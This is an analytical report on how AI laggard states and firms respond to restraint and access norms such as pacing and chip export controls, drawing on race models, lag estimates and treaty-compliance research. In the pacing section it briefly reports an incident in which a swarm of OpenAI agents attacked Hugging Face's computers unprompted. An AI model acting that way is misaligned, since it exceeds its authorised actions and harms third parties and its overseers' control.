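# How states and companies that trail in AI respond to norms that do not benefit them

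## Who counts as a laggard, and when a norm offers them nothing

Governments have long made rules about dangerous technologies, such as bans on chemical weapons, limits on what warships may do to merchant vessels and restrictions on who may own nuclear arms. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and some politicians have proposed comparable rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence. These rules are examples of norms. A norm here means a shared rule of conduct that actors can keep or break, whether it is a treaty, a voluntary pledge or only an expectation. Proposals for AI norms mostly concern a few companies and two governments at the front of the field. Every other state and developer must also decide how to respond to such norms, and a reason that persuades a leader may do little to persuade one far behind.

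### Behind in what, and for how long

A leader is a state or company at or near the most advanced level in some capability. A laggard is one too far behind the leaders in that capability to match them within the period a norm covers. The same state or company can therefore be a leader in one capability and a laggard in another. In frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day, China trails the United States but leads almost every other state. A drone maker can be first in its own market and years behind in language models. A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind it as a leader, while a cap on the training of large models would hardly affect it. The newsletter writer Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, similarly distinguishes the American companies that dominate frontier models from China's strength in robots and other AI for the physical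 world.

Whether a developer counts as a laggard also depends on the period considered. Suppose the leaders pause for a year while a developer three months behind continues at its old speed. It catches up in about three months, so it never counts as a laggard with respect to that norm. If the pause binds everyone, the gap stays at three months all year, and the same developer is a laggard throughout.

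### The gap in late 2026

Three American companies led in AI in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The followers that outsiders can measure most easily are open-weight developers, who release their models' parameters for anyone to download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of each leading open model and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind by this count. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. An American company therefore trailed a Chinese one by about three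 months in a field that the United States leads. This is another reason to consider states and companies separately when asking who has fallen behind.

Estimates of the lag vary with the measure used. A fit in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, put it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity skills. All of these estimates rest on released models. The real gap may well be wider because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

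A lag measured in days also does not show when the follower will catch up. In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would draw level in about eleven months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) could instead stretch China's lag to as much as nine months. The evidence does not settle which trend will prevail, and so whether Chinese developers will count as laggards under a norm of one or two years.

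Most states are not competing to build leading AI models. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, using figures from late 2025, lists only seven countries with a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), which draws on the same work, puts China's best model 5.3 months behind the frontier and South Korea's 5.9 months behind. It also puts the United States and China's combined share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 86%. The lag figures are a year old and the order of the followers may have changed, but the concentration of hardware has probably not shifted as fast.

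Countries without a frontier developer still use AI. People in nearly 150 countries use it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). Microsoft found the highest adoption rate, 59.4%, in the United Arab Emirates, which it counts among the countries without frontier-level development. A norm on building frontier models matters to such a state mainly because it affects the products the state can buy and the dangers the state has to live with.

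### What the calls for pacing asked for

The most prominent norm under discussion in late 2026 was pacing, which means slowing frontier AI development so that safety work and institutions can catch up. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need. The signatories did not say when to use those tools. About a week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) defined pacing more exactly as moderating the time at which AI systems above a specified level of capability come into existence within a given jurisdiction.

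Then in September the head of the company in front took it up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in an incident that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed three steps:

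1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access of the kind employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

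This slowdown lets training continue while companies take longer to make each model safe, so it is much less than a halt. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, whose companies are also leaders or near-leaders, quickly agreed with the call, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

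The proposed terms give that objection some force. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This reassures an American competitor or legislator, but a reader in Beijing or at a fifth-place company learns from it that the plan is meant to preserve the current ranking.

### Restraint norms and access norms

A restraint norm limits what anyone may build or do. Pacing, a pause in training, and a ban on a weapon are all examples. An access norm limits who may obtain a capability. Export controls on advanced chips are the main example in AI, and the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons are the best-known older one.

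Restraint norms and access norms affect a laggard in nearly opposite ways. A restraint norm stops the leader first, since only the leader has reached the limit. A state with no frontier developer gives up nothing when the norm takes effect, though it may later. A developer three months behind reaches the limit in about three months. Under an access norm, the leader keeps what it has, and the laggard is worse off from the first day.

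Restraint norms and access norms mix in practice. Followers learn from leaders, and Lifland and colleagues argue that restraint in the United States alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal. If they are right, a restraint norm would affect China somewhat as an access norm does, even if China never signed it. The proposals also combine the two. By November, Amodei (2026) was describing the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". China would then be invited into a restraint norm while remaining the target of an access norm, and its government can hardly judge the first without considering the second.

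How much either kind matters to a laggard depends partly on what the leader could do with its lead. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to secure a state's aims against all rivals and to last. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take seriously the possibility that AI far beyond human ability could give one state such an advantage and replace a world of rival states with a hierarchy. They also report two doubts. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, so the lead might never be large enough. Others think espionage would soon spread the advantage, so it might not last. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list keeping a lead in AI and turning it into a decisive advantage as separate challenges for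 any American national project. A laggard that believes in decisive advantage has strong reasons to want the leader restrained and equally strong reasons to resent an access norm, which might exclude it permanently.

### Testing the phrase "cannot benefit"

To say that a laggard "cannot benefit" from a norm may mean that it gains nothing whatever, or that it gains less than it gives up. Only the first is exclusion in the strict sense. The second is a matter of adding up:

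*Net benefit = reduced shared risk + restraint on the rival + side payments − forgone capability − lost chance to catch up*

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds the first two of these terms into a model of two competing firms. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of a safety threshold. The trailing firm therefore faces a danger that its rival creates, and it gains when the rival slows down. Before any disaster, each firm earns a profit of exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and the rival's progress lowers it at the rate β.

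Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm gains more from a step of its own progress (α) than it loses from a step of its rival's (β). A pause that holds both firms back equally therefore lowers both firms' profits, unless it also lowers the risk of disaster. Their model gives both firms the same top speed, but its profit formula can also be applied to firms with different speeds, and then a much slower laggard can benefit from a pause. If the leader would have advanced five steps in the time the laggard took to advance one, stopping both helps the laggard whenever α is less than five times β, even with no risk of disaster.

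In an example with invented numbers, a one-year pause binds everyone and cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 3% to 1%. The laggard values survival at 100, so the two-point reduction is worth 2. It gives up uses of AI worth 1 and a 10% chance of catching up. Catching up would have been worth 30, so the lost chance is worth 3. The example assumes for now that the laggard places no value on holding the leader back. The net is 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, so the laggard is better off without the pause. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

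| Illustration | Shared risk | Restraint on rival | Side payment | Forgone uses | Lost catch-up | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | +2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Laggard receives a payment of 2.5 | +2 | 0 | +2.5 | −1 | −3 | +0.5 |
| Laggard believes risk falls by 5 points | +5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| Laggard believes risk does not fall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Laggard had no chance of catching up | +2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
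| Pause removes a 10% chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage, which would cost the laggard 30 | +2 | +3 | 0 | −1 | −3 | +1 |

Any side payment above 2 turns the laggard's loss from the pause into a gain. So does a belief that the pause cuts the risk by more than four percentage points, though a laggard who expects a cut of five points must think the risk is greater than 3% to begin with. Perhaps the least expected result in the table is that a laggard with no chance of catching up gains from the pause, because it has no lead to hope for and so gives up nothing. By this calculation, a close follower such as China should be harder to bring into a pause than a country with no developer. China may still be willing to join, since Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, China's government may care less about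 losing the chance to catch up than the US government supposes.

The sum compares a world in which the norm binds everyone, including the laggard, with a world without the norm. A positive total gives the laggard a reason to want the norm to exist, but a weaker reason to follow it, because the laggard might do even better by breaking the norm while everyone else follows it.

A norm strictly excludes a state from benefit only if all three positive terms are zero, and few norms meet that condition. A catastrophe that spread across borders would also harm countries that had no part in causing it, so a restraint norm that works at all gives every state some benefit. An access norm aimed at one country comes closer to strict exclusion, because the leader remains unrestrained, the excluded state receives no payment, and it may see no reduction in any danger it cares about. Even then, the excluded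 state gains a little if the same controls keep a weapon away from terrorists who might have used it there. So "cannot benefit" usually means "loses on balance", which payments or a change of mind can reverse.

How much a laggard would benefit from a halt depends heavily on its estimate of the risk, and people who have thought hard about that risk disagree widely. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regard loss of control over AI, probably followed by human extinction, as the default result if superintelligence comes soon. A government that agreed would count the benefit of a halt in tens of points, and the other terms would barely matter. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small and rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. A government that saw no danger would find only disadvantages in a halt. The leaders know their own models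 best, but a freeze would protect their position, so a laggard has some reason to discount what they tell it about the risk.

### Seven responses

A laggard that has made this calculation, correctly or not, can respond in seven broad ways, most of which try to change one of its terms. Compliance means keeping the norm, which is easy when the laggard could not have gained the forgone capability anyway. Free-riding means enjoying the safety that others' restraint produces without sharing the burden. Bargaining means asking for a benefit in return for consent, as governments do when they demand access to AI. Refusal means openly rejecting the norm and continuing to do what it forbids. Substitution means using methods the norm does not cover to make up in one field for what the laggard lacks in another. Evasion means secretly obtaining or doing what the norm forbids, for instance by smuggling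 chips past export controls. Sabotage means damaging a rival's capability instead of building one's own, which imposes by force the restraint that the norm failed to provide.

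## What models of technology races predict for the side that is behind

Whether a laggard gains by following a norm depends partly on what the leader does, and the leader's best choice depends in turn on what the laggard does. Researchers usually study such problems with game theory. They specify each player's options and what each player gets from every combination of choices, then look for an equilibrium, a set of plans from which no player would gain by departing alone. Economists and political scientists have built several such models of races towards a dangerous technology. Depending on their assumptions, the models predict that the player who is behind will race as fast as it can, cut corners on safety or give up.

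### A leader that slows and a follower that races

Fudenberg and Koh's model is the closest of these to the pacing proposals. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps its capability but adds nothing to it. Neither firm can change the safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions and rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster may happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap grows. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns the profit already described, exp(αA − βB).

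In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the firm behind races for as long as it is behind. The leader may first advance to a chosen distance above the threshold, and then it pauses until the threshold or the rival catches up. A leader already on the threshold moves with it at speed g while the follower closes in. Once the firms are level on the threshold, both move at speed g.

The follower has no reason to hold back, because only the more capable firm's position creates risk. As long as the follower stays below the leader's level of capability, it can build more and raise its profit without adding to the risk. In public-goods terms, it free-rides on the leader's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh add that if the follower slowed down, the leader would be less willing to do so.

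The leader gives up its lead under this arrangement. If α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and the leader is one unit ahead, it earns about 1.22 times what it would if the two were level, and the follower earns about 0.74 times as much as it would if they were level. If the threshold rises at g = 0.5 and the leader keeps to it, the follower draws level after two periods and both figures become 1. A leader accepts this when the safety it gains is worth more than the lead. If the threshold is too far below the leader's position, waiting takes too long and the leader races forever.

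The firms in the model have the same top speed, so the follower catches up if the leader slows for long enough, and never does otherwise. Many real laggards have a lower top speed than the leader. A laggard whose top speed was below g would fall further behind even while the leader paced itself at that threshold. The fear that pacing gives away the lead therefore applies to close followers, and hardly at all to states and companies that are far behind.

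### What joint pacing is worth

The simplest case to calculate is a tie, with both firms on the threshold. Let the hazard of disaster be a constant h per period anywhere above the threshold, and let the firms discount future profits at r = 0.15, with α, β and g as before. When two level firms advance together, each one's profit grows at α − β = 0.1 times their common speed. Measured in units of today's profit, the two joint paths are worth:

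*Joint pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10*

*Joint racing = 1 / (r − α + β + h) = 1 / (0.05 + h)*

Racing is worth 14.3 at h = 0.02, so both firms prefer it, but it is worth only 7.7 at h = 0.08. The two paths are worth the same at h = 0.05.

This comparison does not prove that either path is an equilibrium, because a firm chooses only its own speed. Suppose a leader keeps to the threshold for two periods instead of racing, and so ends up one unit less capable. If its rival slows too, the logarithm of the leader's profit falls by α − β = 0.1. If the rival keeps racing, it falls by α = 0.3. By slowing, the leader avoids at most two periods of hazard, or 2h. At h = 0.08 that is 0.16, which is enough to justify slowing only if the rival slows too.

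The cutoffs that Fudenberg and Koh derive follow the same logic. Below h = (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.05, tied firms cannot sustain permanent joint pacing, though at a discount rate this low the proof leaves room for partial slowdowns. Above h = (1 − g)α, here 0.15, pacing is an equilibrium and a race by everyone is not. Between these cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria, so at h = 0.08 two firms that would both prefer to pace may still race because each expects the other to. For hazards up to the higher cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent joint pacing is sustainable exactly when it is worth at least as much as joint racing, so comparing 10 with 7.7 is the right test. Each firm paces while the other does because any departure would lead both to race forever.

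Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. With g = 0.8, they fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and at h = 0.08 everyone racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The results so far assume that each firm can see how capable the other is. In another version of the model, a new system becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create risk, only after a lag. A firm that secretly races from a tie can then build a lead before its rival reacts. In the worked case at h = 0.08, firms can sustain pacing with lags of up to about 3.1 periods, but with longer lags a firm gains by cheating. Above the higher cutoff, they can sustain pacing with any lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators who can see internal models would make pacing easier to sustain, which is a theoretical reason for the first step in Amodei's plan.

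Being able to observe a rival does not always prevent disaster. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is irreversible and each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting to see the other stop first.

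### Races with a single winner

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, both firms keep earning until a disaster strikes, and neither wins the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) assumes instead that the first team to build powerful AI wins. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

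When everyone's capabilities are public, the gap Δ between the top two teams determines the outcome. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.6. The second team gains nothing by cutting its safety further and never wins, but the leader takes more risk because that team is close behind.

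The result changes if each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and full enmity, each team then sets its safety level at half its capability, up to the maximum. Weak teams, which have the most reason to suspect they are behind, take the fewest precautions.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the less capable state sometimes wins and its own safety matters too. The less luck counts, the more a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning, and the more dangerous the race usually becomes. When capabilities are public knowledge, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Overall, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when luck counts for little.

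The laggard is usually less careful than the leader. As the role of luck approaches zero, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6 for the leader and 0.3 for the laggard. The danger also grows if the loser's tests, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. In the version where no state knows its own capability, each state chooses half as much safety when enmity is full and both states' precautions count equally, because each then bears a larger share of the burden of its precautions than it receives of the safety they produce.

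Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the United States in the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of a state that believed it was far behind. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when American officials learned that the estimate was wrong, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode fits the prediction that a state takes more risk when it thinks it is weak and cannot check. But the number of missiles is evidence of haste, and gives little evidence of how carefully either country built them.

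In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard is willing to use a risky technology before catching up only if it is both capable and very hostile to its rival.

Older work on patent races found that laggards often give up. Suppose a patent is worth 100 and a firm far behind has a 10% chance of getting it. If finishing the research would cost 15, the firm expects to lose 5 by continuing, so it stops, and the leader can then reduce its effort. Economists call this the discouragement effect. Fudenberg and Koh trace it to models that Fudenberg and others published in 1983 and that Harris and Vickers published in 1985 and 1987. These models don't include a disaster that would harm every firm, so they cover the laggard's speed but not its safety.

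### Governments that can race or hold back

Two models from the research organisation RAND study races between governments rather than firms. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach artificial general intelligence receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c. If only one accelerates, the other finishes first with probability x, which is below one half.

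The outcome then depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by 2. If c is below 2, the countries face the prisoner's dilemma of the title, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off holding back. If c is above 2, mutual restraint is also stable, provided each country trusts the other to choose it.

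Neither country starts behind in this model, so it makes no direct prediction about laggards, but the same arithmetic can be applied to one. Suppose acceleration would raise a laggard's chance of being first from 5% to 10%. That gain is worth 0.4, too little to justify a loss of 1 while the leader holds back. Once the leader accelerates, both countries suffer that loss anyway, so even a small improvement in the laggard's chances is worth having.

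*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one behind the other, that each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In one setting, the winner takes everything and capability mostly decides who wins. A lead of 0.2 then gives the frontrunner an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, an outcome named Subversion, the laggard's chance rises from 12% to 38%.

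Their formulas imply that this frontrunner pauses, even against a racing laggard, once a catastrophe would be more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard keeps racing until that ratio passes about 3.6. Its limit would be 1.6 if the two were level, and approaches 4.2 as its chance of winning nears zero. Being further behind therefore makes the laggard more willing to gamble, the opposite of the discouragement effect, because racing harms it only if it wins. The exact numbers deserve little weight, since the model covers a single round between two players and the 15% is a judgement based on expert surveys.

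### Races in which the careless developer pays

Evolutionary models follow a population of developers who copy whatever strategy has been doing well instead of calculating the best one. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compared developers who always take precautions with faster ones who never do. In their model, a careless developer loses everything it has gained if a disaster occurs, but the others are unaffected. *To regulate or not* (2019), which presents the baseline model, makes the same assumption but notes that society might suffer too.

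If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize at the end is large, safe development spreads when the risk of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, carelessness spreads and is also better for the population as a whole. Between those levels, carelessness spreads even though everyone would do better with precautions. All developers start level in this model, so it describes the temptation to get ahead.

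Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave once they have fallen behind. Paired participants chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players with a 90% maximum were no more careful than those with a 60% maximum. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

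In a post hoc analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found more unsafe moves among players who were behind. The evidence is weak, because the effect of position just reached statistical significance in their fullest analysis (p = 0.048) and lost it when they left out each player's opening move (p = 0.113). The effect also applied to rounds that followed two safe moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates associate being behind with slightly fewer unsafe moves. There was stronger evidence that people tended to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. If states behave at all similarly, a laggard may respond more to what it sees the leader do than to how far behind it is.

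### Why the predictions differ

| Model | Speed of the side behind | Safety of the side behind |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Races until level | Creates no risk while behind |
| Armstrong and colleagues, public capabilities | Stays second | Gains nothing by cutting further |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, wide and public gap | Competes less | Takes more care |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, narrow and public gap | Competes hard | Cuts precautions drastically |
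| Patent races | Gives up if far behind | No safety choice |
| Abraham and colleagues | Neither side starts behind | Neither side starts behind |
| Roussel and colleagues | Races unless a catastrophe would be very costly | Accepts a 15% risk if it wins |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Chooses the faster move somewhat more often | Accepts more private risk |

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from their assumptions about whose restraint can prevent the disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's restraint can, so only the leader has a reason to slow down. In Abraham and colleagues' model, either country's haste is enough to cause the full harm, so a laggard's caution achieves nothing once the leader has accelerated. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the extreme case, in which each player expects the same loss from catastrophe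 whether or not it races. That loss therefore doesn't affect the players' choices, and they race however severe it would be.

A single large prize also gives a laggard a reason to gamble, but whether it gambles or gives up depends on the cost of staying in the race. In patent race models, competitors pay for every step, so distant laggards drop out. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a hopeless laggard can keep racing at no cost, so it does. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize and no development cost, and each step earns the follower a little more, so it never has a reason to stop.

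AI development partly fits each of these models. Training a frontier model is expensive, which should discourage distant followers, but distillation and open weights make it cheaper to follow than to lead. A government that believes the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage sees a single prize and may gamble to win it. A company that expects to sell AI services for decades is more like the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

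Whether a laggard cuts corners can depend on how much it knows about its position. One that knows it is far behind has little to gain by cutting corners, but one that only suspects it is far behind may cut a lot of them. Since frontier companies keep their strongest models private, laggards may often have to guess how far behind they are.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a state with no AI developer, although most states have none. They also leave out access norms, which work by slowing the side that is behind. The models take each side's capability or top speed as given, so they are much better suited to analyzing a pause than an export control.

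Most formal models of technology races also leave out sabotage. A losing player can go faster, take less care or stop, but it cannot damage the leader. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 strategy games about AI played between 2020 and 2024. The losing bloc often took military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common moves. The evidence comes from three facilitators' recollections, and the players faced no real consequences, but it suggests that the formal models omit an option a losing government would consider.

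When a model does include sabotage, both sides may choose it. In the one-round version of the other RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China sabotage each other even though mutual cooperation would give the highest growth. The deterrence proposal called MAIM relies on governments foreseeing this kind of sabotage. Han and colleagues allow a milder form, in which careful developers slow down careless ones but lose some speed themselves.

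Most of these models also leave out side payments. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) is an exception, extending Armstrong and colleagues' race to firms that promise to share extraordinary profits. Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula also gives a rough idea of when a leader could afford to pay a follower to stay behind. The figures here use α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and count the profit each firm would earn if they were level as 1. If the gap is one unit, the follower would gain 0.26 by catching up and the leader would lose 0.22, so the leader would be worse off paying the follower enough to stay behind. If the gap is two units, the follower would gain 0.45 and the leader would lose 0.49, so a payment between those figures would leave both better off. The follower would still have to trust the leader to keep paying after the gap had grown, which is a commitment problem.

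## Compliance that costs nothing, and restrictive norms promoted by the weak

Most governments could easily keep a promise never to train a frontier AI model, because they have no developer able to train one. Models of the AI race mostly leave out such states, yet they would be most of the signatories to any worldwide norm. Compliance is costless when a rule forbids only what a state could not or would not do anyway. A landlocked country gives up nothing by obeying a limit on submarines, and neither does a rich country that obeys a ban on a weapon its generals think useless. A state shows restraint only when it could do something, expects to gain by it and still holds back.

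When a state gives up nothing by complying with a norm, even a slight reduction in danger is enough to make it support the norm. Its support is weak evidence of what it would do if it had to give something up.

### What a good record of compliance can show

In 1993 the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaties most of the time. They thought lapses came mainly from vague wording or a lack of means, so treaties needed good administration more than penalties. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed what it showed. They defined the depth of a treaty as how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. States gain little by cheating on a shallow treaty, so nearly all of them comply and no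 penalties are needed. A deeper treaty can bring larger joint gains, but it also gives states more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger penalties. High compliance may therefore show only that states agreed to treaties that required little change.

Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) raised a related problem, that states choose which treaties to join. Beth Simmons had found that countries that promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade restricted them less often than other countries did. Von Stein pointed out that the two groups differed before the promise, partly because the Fund discouraged governments from making it until they were ready. Once she adjusted for the reasons countries signed, most of the apparent effect disappeared. In a reply the same year, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins matched signatories with similar non-signatories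 and still found an effect, though they agreed that selection was a real problem.

Defenders of treaties also argue that a promise can change a government's later choices, because courts, opposition parties and foreign partners can press the government to keep it. That makes the rule harder to break than it would be without a treaty. This matters particularly for laggards, which give up nothing when they sign away a capability they don't have. Only once they gain the capability can anyone see whether the treaty restrains them.

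A treaty's overall compliance rate can be very misleading because it counts states that could not have broken the rule. Suppose 100 states sign a ban on a weapon, only 20 of them become able to build it, and 12 of those do. The compliance rate is 88%, but only 40% of the states that could build the weapon (8 of 20) kept the rule. If 30% of the capable states that didn't sign also refrained, the treaty seems to have raised the share that refrained by ten percentage points. Some or all of that difference could exist because states already inclined to refrain were more likely to sign.

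The most useful evidence is therefore what states do after they gain a capability. Even this test can miss a norm's effect, because the norm may persuade a state never to develop the capability, and its restraint then looks like incapacity. The problem is perhaps smaller for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a country with a civilian drone industry or a strong software sector acquires much of what it needs for military AI without deciding to seek it.

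Weapons history fits the argument about depth fairly well. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. They point out that states have been much readier to give up chemical weapons than nuclear ones, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. They also suggest that a weapon may be easier to ban before armed forces rely on it, and cite the ban on blinding lasers, which has held so far.

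Lamberth and Scharre found that an agreement's legal status had little effect on whether states kept it. Fear that a rival would retaliate in kind mattered much more. This is a problem for laggards, because a state that cannot build a weapon cannot threaten to retaliate with it. A laggard may reliably keep its promise and still give the leader no reason to do the same.

### Who signed the military AI declarations

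The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. More than 50 countries endorsed the declaration from the first summit, in The Hague, and more than 60 endorsed the declaration from the second, in Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The United States endorsed both declarations, while China endorsed only the first.

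Neither the United States nor China endorsed the third text, a declaration on military AI from a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day. RSIS counted 40 endorsements later that month, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45.

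Not all of these 45 countries trail in military technology, since they include Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Türkiye, Ukraine and Pakistan. But they gave up very little by signing. The 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessment and testing. The promise to share information on national oversight applies only "where consistent with national security". An expert commission set up through the summits had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that the declaration left this out, and finds the omission unsurprising given the interests of nuclear-armed states. Such principles are easy to keep for countries without military AI, which have nothing to regulate, and they permit nearly everything that countries with plenty of it want to do.

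It is harder to explain why the two leading powers refused something so mild. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a prisoner's dilemma. According to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), governments want responsible limits on military AI but fear limits that a less careful enemy could exploit. American diplomats gave a different reason when they voted against a UN resolution on military AI in November 2025. They objected to what a shallow norm might become, saying the resolution risked starting down the path to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025).

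The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. Its position in military AI can't have changed much in a year, but its administration had changed, so capability alone does not explain the vote. The American government had launched its own norm, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the 2023 summit, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration is voluntary and covers legal reviews, testing, senior oversight and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of it matched existing Pentagon policy, so the United States too had to change little to comply.

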